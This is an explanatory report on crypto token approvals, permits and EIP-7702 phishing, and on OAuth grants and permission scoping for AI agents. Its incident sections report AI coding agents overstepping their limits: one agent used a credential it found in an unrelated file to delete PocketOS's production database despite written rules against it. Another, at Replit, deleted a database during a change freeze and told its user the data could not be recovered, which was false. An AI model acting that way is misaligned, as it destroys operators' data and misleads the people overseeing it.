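Whether an exact approval would have helped SwapNet's largest victim depends on how much that person meant to trade. If they meant to trade the whole $13.34 million, an exact approval would have exposed the same sum during those 24 seconds. Matcha Meta's default would have prevented the theft because it limited the amount and tied the approval to one trade. This is closer to Hardy's capability, since the authority comes with a particular request.

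The RiskAmount was the most an attacker could take from each account. Attackers often took less, but the owner's intentions affected neither amount. Audit Your Contracts calculates that approvals to LI.FI exposed about $24.6 million on Ethereum, roughly twice what the attacker stole there. The attacker took nothing from one account that had approved 1 million USDC and held 2.8 million. In the past attacks for which Ruaro and colleagues could estimate losses, thieves took about $9 million of the $14.7 million they could have taken.

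Some services need an approval that covers more than one payment. Unlock, a membership system, uses approvals to collect recurring fees, so members have to leave an approval in place between payments. Revoke.cash reports that in late November 2026 an attacker passed a governance proposal that would give them control of Unlock's membership contracts on Base, and so of the approvals members had given those contracts. Members who had approved only one year's fees could lose no more than that amount.

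## What did signed permits fix, and what new risk did they create?

An exact approval would have reduced many of these losses, but it requires Alice to make an extra transaction whenever she trades. A permit removes that transaction. It is a message that Alice signs with her private key, and someone else can submit it to the ledger and pay the fee. Permits make limited permissions cheaper to grant. But they also help thieves, because a victim can sign one for free and the ledger shows nothing until the thief uses it.

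### How ERC-2612 works

Under ERC-20, the token contract treats an approval as Alice's if her account sends the transaction. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) points out that she therefore needs ether for gas even if she only wants to use her tokens. It adds a `permit` function, which has the token contract check Alice's signature instead of the sender's address.

For a swap of 100 USDC, Alice would sign a message with five fields.

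| Field | Alice's entry | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `owner` | Her own address | Identifies whose tokens the permit covers |
| `spender` | The exchange's address | Identifies who may draw on the allowance |
| `value` | 100 USDC | Sets the size of the allowance |
| `nonce` | The next number in her sequence | Stops anyone from using the same signature twice |
| `deadline` | 12:30 today | Sets the last moment at which the token contract will accept the message |

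The signed data also identifies the token contract and the blockchain, so a permit for USDC on Ethereum should not work for another token or on another chain.

Alice's wallet creates the signature on her device. Nothing reaches the ledger yet, so there is no fee. The exchange's website can then include the signature in the swap transaction. When that transaction runs, the exchange's contract calls `permit` on the USDC contract. The USDC contract checks the signature, nonce and deadline, then writes 100 into the same allowance table that `approve` uses. The exchange's contract then calls `transferFrom` as usual.

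Storing the allowance still costs gas, but the charge is now part of the swap transaction. A third party, called a relayer, can also submit transactions for Alice and pay the gas, so that she needs no ether.

Any address may submit a permit. Lundfall considers this harmless to the signer, because the allowance goes to the named spender no matter who submits it. But whoever receives the signed permit can choose when or whether to submit it. Lundfall suggests a short deadline to limit that choice, though the standard also accepts one so distant that the permit effectively never expires.

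ERC-2612 does not require a limited amount either. DAI's earlier version of `permit` has no field for the amount and sets the allowance to zero or to the largest number the contract can store. A permit can therefore create the same unlimited allowance as an ordinary approval, with one fewer transaction.

### What the deadline limits

The deadline in an ERC-2612 permit limits when someone can create the allowance. It does not limit when the spender can draw on it.

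Suppose Alice signs her permit at noon with a deadline of 12:30. The exchange submits it at 12:10 and draws 60 of the 100 USDC. It can still draw the other 40 after 12:30, even a year later, because the permit created an ordinary ERC-20 allowance with no end date.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the signatures that AI agents use for payments, confirmed that tokens can still be drawn after a permit's deadline. The researchers copied the code of USDC and other contracts from the layer-2 network Base and ran it locally with 300 randomly generated payment instructions. For each one, they submitted a permit before its deadline and tried to draw the tokens 61 seconds after the deadline. All 300 attempts succeeded. So did all 300 attempts to send the tokens to someone other than the intended payee, because the permit has no field for a recipient. The researchers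 note that the repetitions check how the code behaves and don't estimate how often late draws happen in practice.

ERC-2612 could have included an end date for the allowance. Lundfall mentions a token called Stake whose `transferFrom` function works only until the expiry time in the permit. The standard instead followed the version that Uniswap was already using.

OAuth has a similar gap, since an authorization code expires within minutes but the grant an application obtains with it can last for months.

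### Permit2 and the approval beneath it

ERC-2612 works only if the token contract includes the `permit` function. Uniswap Labs' *Introducing Permit2 & Universal Router* (2022) explains that tokens launched before the standard did not support it and some newer tokens had not adopted it. The company also wanted to replace unlimited approvals to individual applications.

Its solution, Permit2, is a shared contract that sits between applications and tokens. Alice first sends an ordinary transaction approving Permit2 to spend her USDC. After that, applications can submit a message she has signed to Permit2, which calls `transferFrom` for them. This works with any ERC-20 token. Permit2 has no owner and nobody can upgrade it, so its developers can't add a flawed module later, as happened at LI.FI.

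Permit2 accepts two kinds of permission, the first of which is for a single transfer. In Uniswap's *Signature Transfer*, the owner signs a message that covers the token, a maximum amount, the spender, a nonce and a deadline. The spender later supplies the recipient and the exact amount. Permit2 then makes the transfer and marks the nonce as used, so no allowance remains.

Here the deadline does limit the transfer itself. When You and colleagues tried to use these signatures 61 seconds late, all 300 attempts failed. The spender could still send the tokens to the wrong recipient in all 300 trials. To prevent this, an application can ask the owner to sign extra terms, which Uniswap calls a witness. These could include the recipient, or the smallest amount of ether that Alice will accept for her USDC. The contract that uses the signature must then enforce those terms.

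The other kind of permission is a reusable allowance. Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* gives it a deadline for submitting the signature and a separate expiration date for the allowance. Permit2 therefore adds the expiration date that ERC-20 and ERC-2612 allowances lack.

| Method | What the signature's deadline limits | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 approval | Has no such deadline | When the spender uses it up or the owner overwrites it |
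| ERC-2612 permit | Creating the allowance | When the spender uses it up or the owner overwrites it |
| Permit2 reusable allowance | Creating the allowance | On its expiration date, or earlier if the spender uses it up or the owner cancels it |
| Permit2 single transfer | Making the transfer | After one transfer or at the deadline |

Even a single-transfer signature can create a confused deputy. Uniswap warns about contracts that accept any valid Permit2 message without checking who presents it. If Alice signs a message for such a contract, an attacker who sees it can present it first and redirect her tokens. Unlike with the old approvals to Furucombo, the attacker can take only the amount she signed for, and only until someone uses the signature or it expires.

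All of this depends on the approval Alice first gave to Permit2, which You and colleagues say is usually unlimited. Uniswap tells developers that this approval typically doesn't expire. The USDC contract still records an unlimited allowance with no end date, and Permit2 enforces the narrower limits. If Permit2 works correctly, the unlimited approval alone does not let an application take anything. But with that approval in place, one more signature can be enough to move the owner's whole balance, even of a token with no `permit` function.

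Uniswap's *Get a quote* documents a service that other developers can use to trade through the exchange. The service's `permitAmount` setting also defaults to `FULL`, an unlimited amount, though developers can choose `EXACT` instead. Uniswap says the signed message is valid for 30 days, a clear improvement on an approval with no end date. But fees can't explain why the amount is still unlimited, because another signature would cost Alice no gas. The advantage Uniswap gives for `FULL` is that it may save the user from signing again for the same token.

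### A permit theft from the victim's side

*Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how thieves promote fraudulent websites on Twitter, Telegram, Instagram and Discord. Suppose Alice visits one of these sites to claim free tokens. The site asks her to connect her wallet, which reveals her address. The site can then look up what she owns and prepare a permit for her most valuable token, with the thief's address as the spender.

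Alice's wallet shows a request to sign a message. There is no gas fee, and she may have signed similar requests many times, because many applications use a signed message as a login. Unlike a login message, which proves that she controls her address, a permit lets someone else move her tokens. The wallet may display the difference, but she has to notice it and understand what the fields mean.

After a user signs a malicious permit, her balance and allowances are unchanged, and no transaction appears in her history. The thief can use the permit immediately or wait until she holds more tokens, as long as the deadline has not passed and the nonce is still valid. The thief then pays the gas to submit the permit and calls `transferFrom`, so she may not notice anything is wrong until her tokens are gone.

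An ordinary phishing approval is easier to detect than a phished permit. BadgerDAO's attacker collected approvals for three weeks before the main theft, and all of them were visible on the ledger. Had the attacker collected permits instead, none would have appeared there until the thefts began. Revocation tools find approvals by reading the ledger, so they cannot list a signature that only the thief holds.

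If Alice realises her mistake in time, she can cancel an unused ERC-2612 permit. Lundfall notes that if Alice submits a permit herself, this can invalidate others she has already signed, because it uses up the nonce. She needs ether to do this, although she didn't need any to sign the fraudulent permit. Thieves can therefore target accounts that hold tokens but no ether, which could not have paid for an ordinary approval.

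### Why 46% is not the risk of signing a permit

Chen and colleagues searched Ethereum for phishing between 31 December 2022 and 27 October 2023. In the token contracts they examined, they classified 6,414 of 13,877 successful permit transactions (46.22%) as phishing, compared with 209,318 of 4,207,423 for `approve` (4.97%).

They identified these cases by working backwards from suspicious transfers. Their program looked for a sender who moved all of another account's tokens and was not on a list of known exchanges and applications. It then searched the victim's history for the approval or permit that had authorised the sender.

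This method can miss a thief who leaves some tokens behind, and it can flag a legitimate application that isn't on the list. When the researchers checked the program's May 2023 results by hand, they found 84 mistakes among the 12,050 transactions it had flagged as various kinds of phishing. Four of those mistakes involved approvals or permits. These errors are too few to explain the 46% figure.

The small number of permits matters much more. There were about 300 approvals for every permit, so a few thousand thefts had a large effect on the percentage. The count may also leave out many legitimate permits. Honest applications often include a permit in a larger transaction, such as a swap, while a thief can submit one directly, so the researchers would have missed most legitimate permits if they counted only direct calls to `permit`.

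Suppose applications had submitted another million permits as part of swaps during the same period. Including them would reduce the phishing share from 46% to about 0.6%, with the same number of thefts. Alice therefore can't use the published percentage to judge how likely she is to lose money when she signs a permit on a legitimate exchange. Her risk depends mostly on whether she is on the real website and whether the request names the right spender.

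Phishing approvals still outnumbered phishing permits by about 33 to 1. But thieves were already using permits regularly in 2023, with 6,414 phishing permits in 300 days, or about 21 a day.

### Losses from 2023 to early 2026

The security firm Scam Sniffer tracks thefts in which someone signs a harmful transaction or message on a phishing website. Its figures cover Ethereum and compatible blockchains and include ordinary approvals and direct transfers as well as permits.

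| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total losses | $295 million | $494 million | $83.85 million |
| Victims | 324,000 | 332,000 | 106,106 |
| Average loss per victim | $910 | $1,488 | $790 |
| Thefts of at least $1 million | 13 | 30 | 11 |
| Largest theft | $24.05 million | $55.48 million | $6.5 million |

Losses fell by 83% in 2025. Scam Sniffer links losses to market activity, arguing that more people using their wallets means more potential victims. Thieves took the most, $31 million, from July to September, when ether's price rose most strongly. But the connection is loose, since losses were higher in the first quarter, when the market was falling, than in the second, when it was recovering.

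Market activity also does little to explain the drop from 2024. Losses in August, the worst month of 2025, were $12.17 million, compared with a monthly average of about $41 million in 2024. Scam Sniffer suggests that some thieves may have moved to methods it doesn't track, such as stealing private keys and deceiving selected victims personally. Its total also excludes attacks on exchanges and flawed contracts, as well as unreported thefts, so Scam Sniffer calls it a lower bound. The drop is large enough to suggest that this kind of phishing declined, but it doesn't show that people lost less to crypto theft overall.

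Scam Sniffer breaks down losses by type of signature only for the 11 thefts of at least $1 million. Permits, including Permit2 messages, accounted for three of these thefts and $8.72 million, or 38% of the money. Ordinary approvals also accounted for three, worth $5.62 million. Most of the permit total came from one $6.5 million theft in September. Without it, the permit share would fall to about 13%. The 11 thefts made up only 27% of all losses in 2025, so the 38% figure may not apply to smaller thefts.

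In January 2026, losses rose to about $6.3 million, three times the December figure, although the number of victims fell by 11%. According to BeInCrypto, a news site that reported Scam Sniffer's figures, two people accounted for nearly 65% of the total. One of them lost $3.02 million after signing a malicious permit or a request to increase an allowance, so a single signature can substantially change the monthly total.

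### EIP-7702: signing over a whole account

An approval or an ERC-2612 permit covers one token. Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade in May 2025, EIP-7702 has also let a person sign a message that affects everything in an account.

Before EIP-7702, an account controlled by a private key could not run code of its own. Now its owner can attach the code of an existing smart contract to it. That code can, for example, combine an exact approval and a swap in one transaction or enforce spending limits.

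*EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature can give code control of an account. The owner signs an authorization containing the blockchain's ID, the address of the code and the account's current nonce. Someone then submits the authorization in a special type of transaction, and Ethereum records a pointer to the code in the owner's account. Whenever anyone calls the account, the code runs with the account's authority. It can transfer ether and tokens or approve new spenders without another signature from the owner.

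This arrangement, called a delegation, lasts until the owner replaces it or removes it by authorising the zero address. It remains even if the rest of the transaction that installed it fails. The owner can also make an authorisation usable on more than one chain by signing it with the blockchain number set to zero.

The authorization gives only the address of the code, so the owner can't tell from the signed fields what the code will do. Revoking token approvals would not help after a malicious delegation, because the thief no longer needs them. The owner has to remove the delegation itself.

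Qi and colleagues tested three ways to activate malicious code after a victim had signed. The code could run when the victim made an ordinary transaction, when the attacker called the account, or when another application called the account as part of its normal operation. All three let the attacker take over the account and empty it.

Criminals adopted the technique quickly. Scam Sniffer recorded two large cases in August 2025, with losses of $1.54 million and $1 million. In both, the attackers used EIP-7702 to bundle several harmful operations under one signature.

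Qi and colleagues also examined more than 150,000 authorization and execution events involving about 26,000 addresses. Most of the delegations went to a small number of related contracts, which the researchers linked to criminal activity. But they report two to three million delegations a day across major chains, so their sample is small and may not represent ordinary use.

In a later study of seven blockchains, *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts* (USENIX Security 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues identified 924 malicious contracts. They linked more than 63% of EIP-7702 authorization transactions to attacks on ordinary accounts, and found that attackers controlled nearly half of the most frequently authorised contracts. They put the losses at more than 2.3 million, presumably in dollars, with over 10 million more exposed.

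The 63% figure needs the same caution as the 46% for permits, because it is a share of transactions and doesn't measure the risk of accepting an upgrade from a reputable wallet. Qi and colleagues also point out that a malicious delegation can happen without deceiving the owner, since a thief who already has the private key can sign the authorization. Clearer signing screens would not prevent those cases, because the owner never sees a request.

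## Have permissions given to AI tools failed in the same way?

OAuth grants to AI tools have failed much as approvals to Furucombo did. In August 2025 and again in early 2026, intruders broke into a company that stored OAuth tokens for its users, then used those tokens to get into the users' own systems. In April 2026, with no intruder involved, a coding agent deleted a company's live database using a credential it had found in a file.

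### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to the company's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings for Google Workspace, Google's service for work email and documents, appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions.

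*The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security firm Trend Micro, traces the break-in to about February 2026, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole login credentials. In March the intruder entered Context.ai's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai detected the intrusion that month, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the product down. It did not learn until 19 April, after Vercel shared its findings, that the intruder had probably taken tokens.

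By then the intruder had used one of the tokens. Vercel (2026) says the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account and from there got into the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. There the intruder read some customers' environment variables, the settings a hosting company passes to a customer's program. These often include database passwords and keys to other services.

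Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back. The company had no evidence that the intruder had obtained any sensitive variables, according to The Hacker News (2026). Trend Micro points out that new variables were not marked sensitive unless a developer changed the setting. As with unlimited approvals, people who accepted the default got the riskier option.

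Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It told customers to replace the exposed credentials and warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen key might still work elsewhere. It found no tampering with its published software packages and closed the incident on 16 October.

Context.ai points to the employee's broad grant and Vercel's settings, while Vercel, in its bulletin, traces the incident to Context.ai and doesn't mention "Allow All". These explanations are compatible, since the theft happened at Context.ai but a narrower grant might have made the stolen token less useful. Neither company has listed the scopes involved or explained how the intruder got from the Google account to the Vercel account, so it is unclear which limit would have stopped the intruder.

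Context.ai was in a similar position to Furucombo. In both cases, users had given an intermediary permission to act for them, and an attacker exploited the intermediary without needing anything more from the users. Context.ai's attacker didn't need prompt injection. An ordinary web application with the same permissions would have created the same risk.

But Furucombo's attacker had to act through Furucombo's contract, where the team could block the next attempt. Context.ai's intruder had copies of the tokens, which could keep working even after the product closed, until they expired or someone revoked them.

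The damage from the Vercel breach also spread further. It exposed the secrets of customers who had never dealt with Context.ai, whereas Furucombo's users could lose only tokens they had approved.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

An earlier theft, from the AI chatbot Drift, had affected hundreds of companies. Businesses put Drift, which is owned by the software company Salesloft, on their websites, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. The Record reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub from March to June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS environment and stole the tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts on other services.

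Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, between about 8 and 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys. Tokens for Drift's email feature also gave the intruder access to a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but not to other accounts at the same companies, because only those few were connected to Drift. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's tokens.

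SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) notes that most customers probably thought of Drift as just an approved Salesforce app. Connecting it made the security of their Salesforce records depend on Salesloft's cloud systems too.

One victim, Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several hours over the next two days learning how the company organised its records. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. That text contained 104 API tokens, or keys, for Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected to them.

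Some customers had pasted credentials into support requests while trying to fix a problem, though Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Access to support cases therefore also exposed keys to other systems. By contrast, stealing 100 USDC through a token approval doesn't give the thief access to anything else.

### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post from 25 April 2026. The day before, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

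The agent needed an API token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, with the live records of PocketOS's customers. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

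The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation can be plausible without matching how it reached its decision. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so nothing in it would have revealed a mistaken guess.

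Crane says that Railway's token-creation process gave no warning that a token made for domains could delete production data, and that he would not have stored the token if he had known. He also says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says narrower tokens were available, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

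Railway's documentation supports part of each version of events. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an entire account, for one workspace and for a single environment in a project. Crane was therefore wrong to say that tokens could not be limited by environment, and a token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. But these token types limit where a token works, and none is only for managing domains. If PocketOS needed to manage its production domains, even the narrowest token would have had to work in the production environment.

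A Railway customer, brezzy1337, raised the same problem in an undated support thread, *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*. The customer asked for tokens that could only read data or only create things. A Railway employee explained that personal API tokens bypass the scope check applied to OAuth tokens. That check could already block some deletions, because an application using OAuth needs an administrator-level scope to delete a service.

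Some people said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. He had not deliberately given the agent the Railway token, but it could read files and send requests, so it could use any bearer credential it found in those files.

### How closely the cases match an unlimited approval

The grant to Context.ai resembles an unlimited approval on most points. The Railway token differs from one more fundamentally.

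| Feature | Grant to Context.ai | Railway token at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the permission | Context.ai, as an intermediary | PocketOS, in a file that the agent could read |
| Which actions it covers | "Allow All"; neither company has published the exact scopes | Anything the account's owner could do through the API, including deletion |
| On what objects | Data in an employee's work account | Every workspace and project available to the account |
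| Up to what amount | No reported limit | No limit on how much data one request could delete |
| Until when | Still usable when the intruder obtained it | Long-lived |
| Who can use a stolen copy | The intruder used one | Anyone who has it |
| How the owner withdraws it | Through the Google account or its administrator | By deleting the token in Railway's settings |
| What the user sees | A request to allow everything | No warning about deletion, according to Crane |

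PocketOS's Railway token carried the account's own authority, so it was more like Alice's private key than an approval. PocketOS had not created a separate permission for the agent, which it could have limited.

According to Railway's instructions for agents, users who connect an agent through OAuth can now choose which projects or workspaces to share, and access tokens expire after an hour. This limits the new connection, but an agent that can read the user's files could still find an older token with broader access.

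Google Workspace also lets an employer restrict what its employees' accounts may grant to outside applications, as Context.ai's criticism of Vercel's settings implies. ERC-20 has no such safeguard. A wallet can warn Alice about an approval, but the USDC contract has no administrator who reviews her choice of spender.

### Fixed code and changing decisions

Users can check a contract's code before approving it, but an agent chooses its actions as it works. Abdelwahab says an agent's actions are less closely tied to its assigned task than a person's are. An agent may also fail to distinguish staging from production when an API treats them alike. At PocketOS, the agent chose a harmful action while trying to complete ordinary work, although nobody had tampered with its instructions or given it a malicious file.

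Written rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such rules are only advisory, and that the API and its tokens must enforce the limits. Ibrahim and Li reach a similar conclusion about prompt injection. A token that could manage domains but not delete volumes would have blocked the deletion whether the agent had made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions.

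The contrast between agents and contracts is only partial. LI.FI added flawed code after users had approved its contract, and Furucombo was attacked despite an audit. An agent can sometimes recognise a dangerous request and ask for help, while a contract can only make the checks in its code. PocketOS's loss therefore doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes, but it shows that explicit instructions and a well-meaning user were not enough to prevent one.

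### Actions without a unit of value

Alice can limit her possible loss to 100 USDC because each USDC has roughly the same value. Most agent actions have no comparable unit. Railway's published limit for Hobby plan customers is 1,000 API requests an hour, but one request deleted PocketOS's database.

Limiting how much data an agent can read would make bulk theft harder, and it might have slowed the export of Cloudflare's support cases. But the number of records read is a poor measure of the potential damage, because a single support case could contain a working password while thousands of others might contain nothing useful to a thief.

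This also means RiskAmount, the most a spender could take, has no direct equivalent for most OAuth grants. Vercel's employee could not have estimated the damage from the grant to Context.ai by counting the emails and documents in the account, because the account could also be used to reach other systems.

For most agents, restricting the kinds of action they can take and the records or systems they can affect is more useful than setting a numerical limit. PocketOS needed permission to change particular domains, and a cap on the number of changes would have mattered much less. Payments are an exception because money is a natural unit for a limit.

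### Reversing an agent's mistake

Token transfers are normally final, and even BadgerDAO's pause switch could only block later ones. A service can restore deleted data, however, if it has kept a copy.

Crane initially thought PocketOS's recent backups were gone, because Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deleted its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate copies elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane. By then, more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion.

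Other agent mistakes have also been reversible. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not recover the data. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered it.

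In another case, a setup error on engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to treat a live system as safe to delete. The agent erased a database containing years of course data, which Grigorev later restored with help from AWS support, Fortune (2026) reports. These recoveries show the value of keeping a copy that an agent cannot erase, though they don't show how often deleted data can be restored.

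Railway's dashboard already let people undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes immediately. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* describes, and also delayed the deletion of backups. LI.FI's contract had a similar gap in 2024. A safeguard has to cover every route to the same action, because an agent may not use the route designed for people.

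The delay protects data even when a token is too broad and the agent makes an unexpected mistake. But someone has to notice the deletion within two days, and the service may be unavailable until the data is restored. Crane instead proposed a confirmation step that an agent could not complete, such as a text message to the user. This could prevent both the outage and the data loss, but the user would have to respond before every deletion, including legitimate ones.

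Backups and delayed deletion cannot reverse a leak. Vercel's customers could replace exposed keys so that the stolen copies stopped working, but there is no similar remedy for a private email or document once someone has copied it. An undo period is therefore useful for an agent that edits or deletes files, while an agent that reads sensitive data needs limits on what it can access.

### Public allowances and private grants

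Thieves and security firms can read token allowances on the public ledger, but a company's OAuth grants aren't public. Thieves therefore have a harder time choosing targets, although breaking into an intermediary can reveal many grants at once. Users also depend more on the companies involved to tell them about a theft. Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August 2025, three days after the intruder took Cloudflare's data, but Cloudflare didn't learn it was affected until 23 August.

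The delay may have been longer for some Vercel customers. One customer said that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, OpenAI had warned them that a key stored only at Vercel had leaked. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach then.

Companies can inspect their own accounts, but they may not know what to look for. SecurityBrief UK reports that connections between work accounts and AI tools often remain long after setup and are largely invisible to security teams. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application so that other organisations could search their Google accounts for it. Each organisation had to run its own search, whereas anyone can search the ledger for every approval to a known malicious spender.

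Private grants also make the problem harder to measure. Wang and colleagues could count millions of unlimited token approvals from public records. Researchers have no comparable record of broad OAuth grants to AI tools, so they cannot tell from the incidents companies disclose how common these grants are or how often they lead to losses.

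## How finely can an AI agent's permissions be scoped today?

PocketOS needed a token that could only manage a few domains, but Railway did not offer one. OAuth scopes usually have the same limitation. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) explains it by distinguishing operators from operations. An operator is a kind of action, such as sending an email, and an operation is that action with its details, such as which email goes to whom. A scope permits the operator, even when the task needs only one operation.

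### One invoice under four permissions

Suppose Alice tells an agent to email invoice 1042 to a customer, Bob, at an address she gives. The agent can already fetch invoices from her invoicing service. It also needs her mail provider's permission to send the email, and that permission could take four forms.

| Permission | What the agent may do with her mail | What an attacker who steers the agent could do |
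|---|---|---|
| Broad mail scope | Read, delete and send anything | Copy or delete the whole mailbox, or write to anyone in Alice's name |
| Send-only scope | Send any message to anyone | Send out every invoice the agent can fetch, or write to anyone in Alice's name |
| Structured request | Send one message, with invoice 1042 attached, to Bob's address | Change any detail the request leaves out, such as the covering note |
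| Task-level permission | Make the calls that the task implies | Prompt Alice to approve a different call |

Companies often choose broad permissions for their AI agents. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent typically receives credentials at setup for every tool its role might need and holds them during every task.

The send-only scope is a large improvement because an agent that can't read Alice's inbox can't leak her old mail or come across a malicious instruction there. But the agent can still send any number of messages to any address. The provider could define narrower scopes, such as one for mail to Bob, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the number of scopes would multiply with every recipient, amount and other detail.

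Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, replaces the fixed list with structured fields. The agent's application could request one `send` action, with Bob's address as the recipient and invoice 1042 as the attachment. Alice's consent screen could then show the message she is permitting. This permission would be narrower than an exact token approval, which doesn't fix the recipient. These limits work only if the mail provider has defined the fields and checks them on every call.

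Sharma and colleagues argue that in a longer task this amounts to asking the user to confirm every step. That seems too strong when the details are known at the start, because one request can list several operations. Their other objection is harder to answer. If Alice asks the agent to send Bob whichever invoice has been unpaid longest, the application can't include the invoice number in the request, because nobody knows it until the agent looks it up.

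### How PAuth turns a task into a permission

Sharma and colleagues' own system, PAuth, uses the wording of the task as the permission. For the longest-unpaid invoice, it would work as follows.

1. Alice signs the text of her request, and the agent passes it to the mail server and the invoicing server.
2. The mail server's own language model translates the text into a short program. The model doesn't see any emails or web pages, so an instruction hidden in one can't influence the translation.
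3. Ordinary code then extracts the call that the mail server should expect, which is a message to Bob's address with his longest-unpaid invoice attached. The researchers call this expected call a slice.
4. When the agent fetches the invoice, the invoicing server returns it with a signed record, called an envelope, of the request that produced it.
5. The agent passes the envelope to the mail server, which checks the signature and compares the message with the slice. If they match, the message goes out. If the recipient or invoice differs, the server asks Alice.

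The same method works for amounts. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account. If Citi signs a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 but asks the user about a payment of $301.

A server can check only values that it can trace or calculate. It can do neither with text written by a language model, so Alice would be asked about any covering note the agent wrote and any address it had to pick out of an unstructured file.

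The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping. As originally worded, 71 tasks ran without any questions to the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something elsewhere, and after the researchers filled in the gaps, all 100 ran. They also made 634 calls the tasks did not require, for example with a different amount or recipient, and report that PAuth blocked every one. In the paper, "blocked" means the server asks the user, so the protection also depends on the user refusing.

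The 71% figure is probably the better guide to everyday use, since people often leave details out. The researchers suggest the agent could fill them in and have the user sign the new wording. But a misled agent could fill in an attacker's address, and Alice would have to notice it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a manipulated prompt could lead to a broader slice than the user intended.

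PAuth also requires changes from the services. Each server has to run a language model, at an average cost of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests, and PAuth reveals to each server what Alice asked for. A service that hasn't adopted PAuth provides none of these checks, although a trusted intermediary could hold its OAuth token and check calls on its behalf.

### Choosing among the scopes that already exist

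MiniScope is a system that works with existing OAuth scopes. It takes the calls in an agent's plan, finds the scopes that would authorise each one, and selects a set that covers every call. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) explains that MiniScope accounts for which scopes include others and uses a cost model to choose between the remaining options. The user then approves the set.

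The plan for invoice 1042 has two calls, one to fetch the invoice and one to send the message, so MiniScope should choose a read scope at the invoicing service and the send-only scope at the mail provider. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that MiniScope also makes the calls itself, so the agent never holds a reusable credential. In tests on synthetic tasks based on ten applications, MiniScope added 1–6% to the agent's running time. But it can't choose a scope narrower than those the provider offers, so the agent could still email anyone.

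MiniScope assumes that software can determine which of two sufficient sets of scopes is smaller. Xu tested this assumption on the catalogues that Google and Microsoft publish, using the following definitions. Let *A(F)* be all the operations that a set of scopes *F* permits, and let *T* be the operations a task needs. *F* is sufficient if *A(F)* contains *T*. It is minimal if no other sufficient set permits only part of what *F* permits.

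A task can have several minimal sets of permissions, each allowing something the others do not. For example, Google lists two scopes that are each minimal for reading project information in BigQuery, its data analysis service.

| Scope | Operations permitted | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
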